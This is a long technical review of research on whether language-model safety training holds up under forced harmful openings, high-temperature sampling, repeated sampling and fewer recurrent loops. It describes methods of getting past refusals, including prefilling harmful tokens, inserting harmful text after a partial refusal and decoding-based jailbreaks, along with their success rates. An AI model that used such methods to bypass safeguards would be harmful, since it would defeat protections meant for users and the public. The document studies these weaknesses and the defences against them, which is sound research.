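# Whether Safety Training Holds When Language Models Produce Degenerate or Off-Distribution Text

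## Background: how chat models are trained to behave, and what degenerate text is

Large language models are neural networks that write text one small piece at a time. The companies that offer them as chat assistants train them to refuse harmful requests, be honest and keep the character of an assistant, mostly using short, orderly conversations. In use, a model may instead repeat a phrase hundreds of times, produce incoherent text because someone chose an unusual setting, or write for so long that its text no longer resembles any example from its training. Text is degenerate when it has collapsed into repetition or incoherence, and off-distribution when it differs from the training examples in content, form or length. A long, coherent document can therefore be off-distribution without being degenerate. Whether a model still behaves as trained when it produces such text depends on how it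 generates text and what its training covered.

### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far, the network computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

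Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can change. A lower temperature favors the more probable token. In a vocabulary of two tokens with logits 2 and 0, the more probable token has a probability of about 98% at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 73% at 2. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so its choices involve no chance.

The software picks a token, adds it to the text and feeds the whole text back into the network to predict the next one. This repeats until the software picks a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. The full sequence, context and response together, is called a trajectory, and each token in it depends on all the tokens before it.

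### From base model to chat model

Developers first train a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares a base model with a chat model using an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on that base, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

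Turning a pretrained model into a chat model takes several kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies. The objective is still next-token prediction, but it counts only the tokens of the reply, not those of the user's message. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has judged better. In the classic version, a separate reward model learns to score replies so that the probability of preferring reply A to reply B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then has the chat model write replies and adjusts it toward those that score well. In mathematics and coding, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model.

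*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps: training on examples, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning. Lambert says the first step used roughly 10,000 examples. Amazon's recent and unusually well-documented Rufus-Air recipe starts with 9.01 million examples, followed by seven stages of reinforcement learning (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, *Rufus-Air*, 2026).

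Reinforcement learning usually carries a brake. The quantity it maximizes is

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

where the reference model is a saved copy from before this stage and β sets the strength of the brake. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over every possible next token x, and it is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. For example, a tuned model might give the first word of a refusal a probability of 90% where its base model gives 10%. If one other word takes up the rest in each case, the sum is about 1.76. Researchers also use the measure after training, comparing a tuned model with its base model token by token to see where training changed the probabilities. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More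 Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and found that the change was concentrated in the first few tokens of a response, a pattern they call shallow alignment.

Safety training is the part of a chat model's training that teaches refusal, honesty, and the assistant's character. Refusal means declining to help with a harmful request. Honesty means admitting ignorance and not asserting falsehoods. The assistant's character is the steady identity and manner of a helpful AI system, rather than one of the many other voices a base model can produce. Developers mix safety training with the rest of the training. For example, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists harmlessness and honesty alongside helpfulness and style as aims of preference training.

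Safety training works well on ordinary requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on SORRY-Bench, a standard set of harmful requests. A second model judged whether each answer gave substantive help. The unsafe rate was 39.0% for the base model, 3.9% for the finished chat version and 7.6% for the version that reasons at length before answering.

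### What the training examples look like

Every example reaches the model in a chat template, a fixed format whose special tokens mark where the system's instructions, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin and end. Developers also clean the examples. For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues repaired malformed tags and incomplete final turns, dropped records with no usable assistant reply, and ran automatic checks that the turns were in a valid order. Because of this formatting and cleaning, the training examples at this stage seldom include malformed conversations.

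Not all training examples for current models are short. The Rufus-Air data allow examples of up to 120,000 tokens, and dividing the trained tokens by the number of examples gives an average of roughly 2,100 for general chat and 9,700 for coding agents, which write and run code over many steps. But the long examples are mostly mathematics and code, and safety is not one of the dataset's six categories, though general chat may well include some refusals. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a model from Nvidia, lists safety among its supervised data, in training sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. Each sequence packs many separate examples end to end, so its length doesn't show how long a typical refusal is. Safety examples seem to be short where papers describe them. For instance, the safety set in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) pairs short task requests almost always with refusals.

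### How text leaves familiar ground

During supervised training, the model predicts each token from the tokens that actually came before it in the example, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, distinguish these two situations because a model can be very good at the first and still fail at the second. An odd token becomes part of the context for every later token, which makes that context slightly unlike anything in the examples and the next prediction a little less reliable. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) hypothesizes that this accumulation of errors is a likely reason for repetitive and incoherent output.

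Reinforcement learning narrows the gap, since the model then trains on text it wrote itself, but does not close it. As Lambert explains, such updates stay local to responses that the model already gives appreciable probability. A trajectory that appears once in a million samples will almost never receive a reward or a penalty.

Longer responses have more chances to go off-distribution. As a simplified example, suppose that each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the text off-distribution, independently of the others. The chance that a response of n tokens stays in distribution throughout is then 0.999ⁿ, which is 82% for 200 tokens, about 13.5% for 2,000 tokens, and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the general form, (1 − ε)ᴸ for an error rate ε and a length L, and note that even a 1% error rate produces at least one wrong token in about 86% of 200-token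 responses.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, so the calculation should not be used as a forecast. One problem is that tokens do not all carry the same risk. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues from earlier measurements that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, while the rest follow almost automatically from grammar and the preceding words. If the 0.1% risk applied only to that 9%, about 83% of 2,000-token responses would stay on-distribution. The paper's model combines other people's results, and nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one task, but the objection to a uniform rate is sound.

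A model's earlier errors also make later errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They then inserted wrong totals into the models' earlier answers. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. This happened in bigger models too, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, reaches a compatible theoretical result. How fast errors accumulate depends on how strongly distant parts of the output constrain one another, so free-form writing fares worse than code.

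Clustering of this kind matters for safety because fewer responses go off-distribution than the simple sum implies, but those that do go further. At a 0.1% rate, a 2,000-token response contains two stray tokens on average. If stray tokens come in runs of ten instead of singly, about 82% of responses contain none, and the rest contain long bad stretches. Models can also recover after going off-distribution, which the formula rules out. Nor does going off-distribution necessarily mean misbehaving, since a model can use a clumsy word in a refusal and still refuse the request.

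### Text degeneration

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), the classic study of collapsed text, predates chat assistants. The researchers gave the openings of web documents to GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters, and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop, meaning that the same phrase appeared at least three times at the end, compared with 0.28% of human text. Loops sustain themselves because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one. This held for the vast majority of phrases the researchers tested, including randomly chosen ones.

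Sampling from the full distribution reduced repetition to 0.22% of continuations but produced gibberish, including an invented species called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together are drawn often enough to make a text incoherent. They proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. At p = 0.95, loops appeared in 0.36% of continuations, and the text was about as predictable to the model as human writing is.

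Developers now apply the same cutoff when they generate training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.8 and p = 0.9, which excluded tokens from the tail. A model trained on such answers learns how to behave only within the likely part of its own distribution.

GPT-2 had no safety training, so these experiments show how text collapses but not what happens to refusals when it does. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that looping decreased as models grew and instruction data improved, then returned with reasoning models.

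### Lost safety and lost ability

A model in an unusual state may keep refusing harmful requests, stop refusing but still be able to answer well, or lose both the refusal and the ability and produce useless text. Evidence is easy to misread because common measurements don't clearly distinguish these outcomes.

Suppose a model declines 95 of 100 harmful requests in normal use and 40 of 100 in some rare state. The refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, doesn't show whether the 55 missing refusals were replaced by working instructions or by babble. Babble doesn't count as unsafe help, so a model can lower its unsafe rate simply by breaking down. The 39.0% unsafe rate for the OLMo base model doesn't show how many of the remaining replies were refusals and how many were rambling. Latif and colleagues address part of the problem by reporting how often a response contains an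 answer at all, and they do not count a missing answer as a refusal. A fuller check would also ask the model harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same state.

A model is likely to give harmful help only if it loses its safety behavior but keeps its abilities. A model that has become completely incoherent can still do harm by stating falsehoods or reproducing a real person's private details from its training data, because neither requires it to follow a request competently.

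### The strong and the weak claim

The strong form of the worry is that safety training covers only typical trajectories, because training can reward or correct only the text that comes up in it. On other trajectories, a chat model would behave like its base model. If this is right, tests should show that in rare states where the chat model is still capable, its refusal rate falls to about the base model's level and the KL divergence between the two models shrinks toward zero.

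The weak form is that safety training covers typical trajectories better than others, so the trained behavior becomes less reliable on unusual trajectories but does not disappear. At least some carryover is likely because the same weights process every text, and a change that training makes for one kind of input will usually affect others. Lambert reports that preference training in particular generalizes well from one domain to another, although clean prose on a new subject is a much milder departure than a page of repeated fragments.

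The weak form is almost obviously true of anything learned from examples, so the important question is how large the loss is. The strong form is much easier to refute. It fails as a general rule if there is even one kind of rare state in which the model remains capable and still refuses much more often than its base model does.

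## Why refusal training acts mostly on the opening words

Whether a chat model refuses a harmful request depends heavily on the first few words of its response. Researchers can test this by writing those words themselves and having the model continue. The model would almost never start a response this way on its own, so the test measures fairly directly how far safety training reaches beyond typical text.

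### A refusal needs only a few words to start

Qi and colleagues gave the first full account of the pattern. They studied two small open chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT, along with their base models. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated each response for harm from 1 to 5, and only responses rated 5 counted as harmful.

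The chat models refused in very uniform language. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and Gemma began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. The researchers then gave the same instructions to the base models and supplied the opening of a refusal for them to continue. The table shows the share of responses that were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
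|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the chat versions scored 0% and 2.1%. The five words "I apologize, but I cannot" therefore made the base models about as harmless as models with full safety training. This happens because people who write those words rarely go on to do what they have just declined, and a base model learns this from its training text. The rates may slightly overstate how harmless the base models were, since a model that apologized and then went off topic would also count as harmless.

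The experiment shows that safety training could make a model refuse nearly every harmful request in an ordinary test by raising the probability of a few opening phrases and changing nothing else. A different measurement is needed to show that real chat models rely on this shortcut.

### Where training changes the predictions

For that measurement, Qi and colleagues paired each of the 330 instructions with a harmful answer, written by a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training they had undone. They fed each answer to a chat model and its base model one token at a time and computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at every position. At the tenth token, for example, both models predict from the instruction and the first nine tokens of the harmful answer. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, when the chat model predicted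 the next token much as its base model did.

An extreme case shows why this matters. The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of answer, given first token)

If training reduces the first factor to zero and leaves the second at one, the model never gives the answer in normal use. But anything that produces the first token, such as a random draw, also produces the rest. A refusal rate measured on ordinary requests cannot reveal this problem.

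Real models are less extreme, but the effect is large. When the researchers forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to begin with the start of a harmful answer, 42.1% of its responses were harmful after five forced tokens, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after twenty and 57.0% after forty. Most of the loss of safety came in the first five tokens, and the rate then leveled off well below 100%. The Llama base model gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time with no forced text, and would presumably do so more often with a harmful opening, so the chat model seems to have kept some of its trained behavior even at forty tokens.

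Further training provides more evidence that refusals depend mostly on the opening words. Six updates on a set of 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful rate from 1.5% to 87.9% and changed its predictions most at the opening tokens. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty on changing the model's predictions, set much higher for the first five tokens than for the rest. A full training run left the harmful rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. Protecting the opening tokens preserved most of the refusals, which is stronger evidence of this dependence than a correlation alone.

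*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence was about 1.8 at the start of responses and fell to about 0.5 later. The first figure is close to the earlier example of a word raised from 10% to 90%. The second is still far from zero, and is roughly equivalent to a rise from 10% to 50%.

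It is harder to say how much of that remaining difference concerns safety, because KL divergence measures every change in a model's predictions, including changes of style. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model still favored more than the chat model did, and most were punctuation, formatting and common words. Qi and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues had already found that the gap between tuned and base models fades over the course of ordinary responses unrelated to safety. The fading may therefore be a general effect of chat training and not specific to refusals.

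### Why later tokens teach the model little

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to what training covers. People who write example replies do not write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so there is nothing there to penalize. This explains why the model never learns what to do in the middle of a harmful answer, but not why training on an entire long refusal should leave the later part of that refusal almost unchanged.

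Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical explanation. It starts from a property they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to carry on with whatever kind of text it has already begun. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of responses if, for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which

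P(next token | request, response so far) > 1 − ε

The assumption is that once a response is far enough along, the base model predicts each next token with probability close to 1, whether the response is a refusal or a harmful answer.

The next step concerns how much training can change a prediction that is already near certain. Training can change it only through the logits. The softmax Jacobian, A, is a table of how much each token's probability moves when each logit moves slightly. Lyu and colleagues show that its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, obeys

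‖A‖² ≤ 1 − p² < 2ε

where p is the probability of the actual next token. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, the size is 0.5 when each has a probability of 50%, and about 0.02 when one has 99%. Near certainty, the same nudge to the logits barely moves the probabilities.

If the logits change with the weights at a rate of at most C, then the gradient of a late prediction (its sensitivity to changes in the weights) is smaller than C√(2ε). Late tokens therefore contribute little to each update, and most of the update comes from the opening, where the base model was not yet going to refuse. The result holds for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimization, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization also lowers the probability of a harmful reply, but the base model is just as sure how to continue that reply, so its later tokens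 contribute little too.

The main theorem extends this from one update to many. It assumes a base model with autoregressive consistency and limits on how steeply and how unevenly the model's predictions respond to its weights. After each update, the late predictions are only slightly less confident, so the next update is also small at those positions. If the learning rate is low enough, the final model's late predictions stay within a chosen distance of the base model's. The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that training teaches the model to refuse in its opening tokens.

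The theorem's result depends largely on the learning-rate condition, which limits the total distance the weights can move, and any model changes little if its weights barely move. Consistency increases the distance the theorem permits. For example, if the late predictions may shift by at most 0.01, the theorem's formula allows the weights to move about ten times as far when the base model is 99.9% sure of each late token as when it is 50% sure.

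Real base models are much closer to the second case. Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, then leveled off at around 0.5. They accept that this supports only a "soft" version of their assumption, but note that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many words could continue the same thought.

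That is a fair description of language, but it weakens the mathematics considerably. At ε = 0.5, the bound √(2ε) equals 1, a value the size of the Jacobian can never reach, so the bound does not restrict it. A direct calculation is more informative. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. An opening word that the base model gave a 5% chance receives a push of 0.95, while late tokens with an average probability of 0.5 receive an average push of 0.5, about half as much. There are also many more late tokens. Qi and colleagues quote one refusal that ran to 325 tokens.

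The size of the gradient alone therefore probably cannot explain why late positions change so little. More plausibly, training on late tokens mostly adjusts the phrasing of a refusal, because the base model would already continue the refusal and its uncertainty is about how to word it. For supervised fine-tuning, the theorem also covers only the refusals in the training data. Qi and colleagues measured divergence on harmful answers, which such data do not contain, so the simpler explanation from coverage is still needed for those answers.

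Bach and colleagues argue instead that the training signal weakens with position, because early tokens influence every later prediction, while a late token affects little beyond its own prediction. If so, any kind of training should have less effect later in a response. If the cause is the base model's confidence, training should reach much further into the response when the later text is something the base model would not have written.

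### Harmful text after a long refusal

If models tend to continue whatever they have begun, the opening words matter only because they come first, and harmful text inserted later could have the same effect. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting off a refusal at a random point, adding a short harmful passage and letting the model continue. This succeeded more than 75% of the time with both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. Longer passages generally worked better, but even ten tokens could make a model comply after a long refusal.

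That figure is hard to interpret because of how they scored success. An attempt counted as successful if none of a list of common refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so changing the subject, giving harmless advice or producing nonsense counted the same as giving working instructions. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and found that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses 56.1% of the time when the first twenty tokens were forced. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the looser scoring in the first may well explain part of the gap.

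Even a substantially lower figure would show that a long refusal does not guarantee that a model will keep refusing. It also means that deepening safety training to cover more tokens from the start is not enough. In the same experiments, training a model to recover from harmful openings protected it less well when the harmful passage came midway.

Models seem to still internally register that a text is harmful as they generate it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signals of harm grow stronger as a harmful response gets longer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes a similar pattern from earlier work on poorly aligned reasoning models. Many of them correctly identified harmful prompts and showed strong internal signs of refusing through most of their reasoning, but those signs dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. In both cases, the information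 was available, but the model did not use it when choosing its next words.

### Training that reaches further into a response

Shallow alignment results from particular training methods, and other methods distribute their effects differently across the response. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to write, at every turn of a conversation, an assessment of what the user wants, a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. In the simpler of their two versions, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for deciding, in the last turn, to refuse if the conversation was known to be harmful and to comply if it was known to be benign.

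On five sets of harmful multi-turn conversations, the average share of safe responses rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, the rate of wrong refusals also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

Ma and colleagues then compared each trained model with an untrained copy given the same instructions to assess and decide. The KL divergence between the two was spread across the tokens where the model would normally write its assessment, rather than concentrated in the first few. It peaked near the decision and declined afterward.

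The untrained copies were already chat models, so the profile covers only what the extra training added, whereas Qi and colleagues measured the full change from a base model. The researchers also scored every model on the same text, the original chat model's direct answer, which contained no assessment or decision. The profile therefore shows how far into a response the training changed the model's predictions, but it doesn't measure those changes within a real assessment.

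They also ran more direct tests, in which they overwrote the model's decision in 104 held-out conversations and had it write only the reply. A forced decision to refuse made even the untrained copies safe every time, much as a few words of apology had worked on base models. A forced decision to comply made the untrained copies far less safe, but the trained models remained much safer than those copies. So the training had changed how the models replied as well as which decision they wrote down.

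The protection still wore off when the researchers forced a refusal and then the start of a harmful reply. The untrained copies lost most of their safety within a handful of tokens. The trained Llama lost safety gradually, while the trained Qwen ended up about level with its untrained copy. Ma and colleagues describe their method as using shallow alignment rather than fixing it. This seems right, because the method moves the decisive stretch of text from a stock apology to an explicit decision, and the text after that decision is only partly protected.

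*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training changed reasoning models beyond the opening words of their responses. Its reinforcement learning method separately scores whether the reasoning assesses the risk, whether the reasoning or the answer contains anything harmful, whether the two agree, and whether the refusal includes useful advice. The KL divergence from the model before this training stayed high throughout responses to harmful requests and low on general tasks. This counts against the view that the training signal must fade with position. It fits better with the explanation from confidence, because the starting model would not have written a careful risk analysis on its own and so had something to learn at every step.

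What the reward measures also seems to matter. On a benchmark that grades reasoning and answers separately, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gave safe answers 98.75% of the time but acceptable reasoning only 27.25% of the time. Training with the four separate scores left answer safety about the same, at 98.88%, but raised acceptable reasoning to 77.92%. Other methods extend the effect of safety training to later tokens without explicit reasoning. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged training nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100.

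### What carries over to degenerate text

The forced passages in these experiments were all fluent and on the subject of the request. None of the experiments tested whether a model would still refuse after a page of gibberish or a looping phrase was forced into its response. The results show that ordinary safety training protects less once a coherent harmful answer has begun. This gives some support to the weak form of the worry about rare states, but it does not show that a model becomes harmful when its text degenerates.

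If anything, autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue what it has begun, should lead it to continue a loop as a loop and gibberish as gibberish. This matches what Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2, where each repetition of a phrase made the next more likely. Nothing in the theory suggests that a model would move from meaningless text to competent instructions for a crime, which would require it to recover its fluency without recovering its refusals.

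If most of the protection lies in the first few words of an answer, an unusual sampling setting or a strange prompt that makes the usual refusal phrases less likely could greatly weaken it, even if the rest of the answer is fluent. Degenerate text late in a response to a harmless request would be less worrying, because the model has no harmful answer to continue.

KL divergence can also mislead when text is degenerate. When a phrase has repeated fifty times, a chat model and its base model may both give the next repetition a probability of 99%, so the divergence between them is close to zero. It would look as if safety training had disappeared, although both models are just predicting the obvious next word. A more informative test would put a harmful request after the degenerate text and compare how often the two models help with it.

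## Sampling settings that training did not use

A refusal depends heavily on its opening words, so a setting that makes those words less likely can weaken it. Temperature is the simplest such setting. La Rosa notes in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) that most systems set it between 0.6 and 1.0 by default, but anyone who runs an open model can raise it without changing the weights.

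### How temperature weakens a refusal

Suppose a model is about to answer a harmful request, and the first token of a refusal has a logit 4 above each of three alternatives. The softmax then gives the refusal token a probability of

1 / (1 + 3e^(−4/T))

The chance that the response starts with something other than a refusal is about 5% at a temperature of 1 and 29% at a temperature of 2. The ranking of the tokens is the same at both temperatures, so greedy decoding would still refuse every time.

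In 2023, Huang and colleagues used this effect as an attack in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. They showed that changing only the decoding settings, such as temperature, could make open chat models give substantially more harmful answers.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in seven newer and older chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They first ran 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, with greedy decoding and noted which ones each model refused. They then drew ten samples per prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, each up to 128 tokens long. They used a vote of three safety classifiers to decide whether each response was a refusal, and a separate detector to flag degenerate text.

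At a temperature of 2, the models kept an average of 91.9% of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding. The figure ranged from 84.0% to 97.9% across models and sets of prompts. This is strong evidence that high temperature does not return a chat model to its base model's behavior, because a model that had reverted would refuse much less often.

When sampling picks a different first word, the model often still refuses, in different words. As the temperature rose from 1 to 2 in Qwen2.5-7B, the share of refusals that began with a stock phrase fell from 75.8% to 51.1%. On harmful prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, the same change raised coherent non-refusals only from 4.3% to 6.2% of samples.

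### One sample and ten samples

Refusals look less reliable when someone can try repeatedly. At a temperature of 2, models gave at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples for between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model.

If every sample independently lost its refusal with probability 8.1%, the chance of at least one loss in ten samples would be 1 − 0.919¹⁰, or about 57%. The measured rates are lower partly because the 8.1% includes degenerate responses, which do not count as coherent non-refusals, and partly because the losses cluster on certain prompts. For example, if 80% of refused prompts never lost their refusal and the other 20% lost it in 40% of samples, the average loss rate would be 8%, but only about 20% of prompts would produce a non-refusal in ten samples.

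Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that inconsistent responses were concentrated in certain topics at ordinary temperatures. He sampled four models on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Fewer than 16 of the 20 responses received the same label for 89.3% of copyright-related requests, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts on which the decision changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at 1. Some of those changes were only between refusal and partial help, and others came from noise in the judge's labels.

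Repeated sampling matters even at an ordinary temperature. Howard and colleagues drew ten samples for each prompt that a model had refused. For Qwen2.5-7B, at least one of the ten was a coherent non-refusal for 17.2% of these prompts at a temperature of 1, and for 25.1% at 2. Temperature made a much larger difference for Llama 3.1 8B, where the figures were 3.2% and 15.6%.

Higher temperatures also add refusals. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,019 of the 1,300 harmful prompts. In an average set of samples at a temperature of 2, it no longer refused about 75 of those prompts but refused about 40 others that it had answered with greedy decoding, so the total fell by only about 35. The two changes partly cancel out for a person who asks once, but the extra refusals offer little protection against someone who keeps trying until the model answers.

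Not every lost refusal leads to harmful help, however, because some of the refused prompts were harmless.

### Why hot sampling no longer produces gibberish

In the past, high temperatures ruined a model's ability to answer along with its refusals. If 50,000 unsuitable tokens each have a logit 15 below that of the best token, the chance of drawing one of them is about 1.5% at a temperature of 1 and about 97% at 2. La Rosa tested thirteen open models, and six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. Their scores fell because more responses ran to the length limit or never gave an answer. The share of wrong answers did not rise.

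Truncation methods such as nucleus sampling prevent this by removing unlikely tokens before the draw. The newer min-p method keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) points out that both methods admit more unsuitable tokens as temperature rises. Top-nσ avoids this by keeping tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest. Temperature rescales all logits equally, so it cannot change which tokens pass. Min-k sets its cutoff from the shape of the sorted logits, which also makes it independent of temperature.

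Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, instead calculate a cutoff from the whole distribution after applying the temperature:

cutoff = Σ pᵢ²

The cutoff in p-less sampling is the probability that two independent draws would give the same token. It is high when the model strongly favors one token and low when many are plausible. In the four-token example at a temperature of 2, the cutoff is about 0.53. The three alternatives have probabilities of about 0.10 each, so p-less sampling removes them and the model always begins a refusal. Min-p with a fraction of 5% has a cutoff of about 0.04 and keeps all three. The choice of truncation method can therefore affect refusals as well as fluency.

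These methods make high temperatures usable. La Rosa found that the best method for each model and task restored accuracy at a temperature of 1.3 to within six points of its level at 0.7. Top-nσ prevented collapse up to a temperature of 2 in all three models he tested at temperatures that high.

Truncation also changes what a safety test can detect. Howard and colleagues found that 99.97% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses at a temperature of 2 were degenerate with its default truncation. An evaluator who counted only harmful answers could have mistaken this for safety. With p-less sampling, the model stayed coherent and kept about 92% of the refusals it gave under greedy decoding, so an evaluator could see that it had lost the rest. The other six models lost refusals with the truncation settings their developers ship or recommend, so the loss does not require an unusual sampling method.

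### Checking for a refusal before sampling

Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, which uses greedy decoding to decide whether to refuse and high-temperature sampling for everything else. It relies on a list of common refusal openings, including some learned separately for each model. It works as follows:

1. The model starts a reply greedily. After each of the first three tokens, the software checks whether the text could still be the start of a known refusal.
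2. If it could not, the software discards the text and samples a new reply from the original prompt at the high temperature. It reuses the stored computation for the prompt, so it wastes only a few tokens.
3. If the text still matches after three tokens, the model continues greedily. The software restarts with sampling if the text later stops matching.
4. If the reply ends or reaches the length limit while still matching, the software returns it as the answer.

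At a temperature of 2, this let the models keep 98.3% of their greedy refusals, up from 91.9%. The share of refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. The median response time for requests that the models did not refuse rose by only 2.2–4.3%, whereas writing a full greedy reply first nearly doubled it.

Most of the remaining losses involve refusals with unusual openings. The check missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, though the model still refused in about four-fifths of those cases when sampled. A variant adds a small classifier that uses the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The classifier predicted greedy refusals almost perfectly, and the variant cut the added time to at most 0.5%.

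The method's main limit is that it preserves only refusals that the model would make under greedy decoding, so it adds no protection for the 281 harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered in that setting. It also preserves mistaken refusals, and it reduced the share of harmless prompts answered by up to 8.1 percentage points compared with ordinary sampling. Someone running an open model on their own computer can leave the method out.

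### Models that run their layers a variable number of times

Another setting can change refusals even when decoding is greedy. Most language models apply each layer once per token, but a recurrent-depth model applies the same block of layers repeatedly:

hₖ₊₁ = f(hₖ, x)

Here x is the input, f is the repeated block, and hₖ is the network's internal state after k loops through that block. Whoever runs the model can choose fewer loops to save time and money.

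For *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (October 2026) tested four versions of Ouro, a model trained to use four loops. They gave the models 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, using greedy decoding. They removed answers with too many repeated words or phrases before scoring safety, so that broken text would not affect the result. The table shows their figures for the two versions with extra reasoning training.

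| Model | Loops | Refused harmful | Refused harmless | Helped with harmful | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 30.6% | 17.3% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| | 2 | 70.5% | 6.2% | 20.5% | 69.2% |
| | 4 | 87.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 77.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 59.6% | 13.3% | 34.4% | 51.7% |
| | 2 | 86.2% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 78.3% |
| | 4 | 88.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 80.0% |

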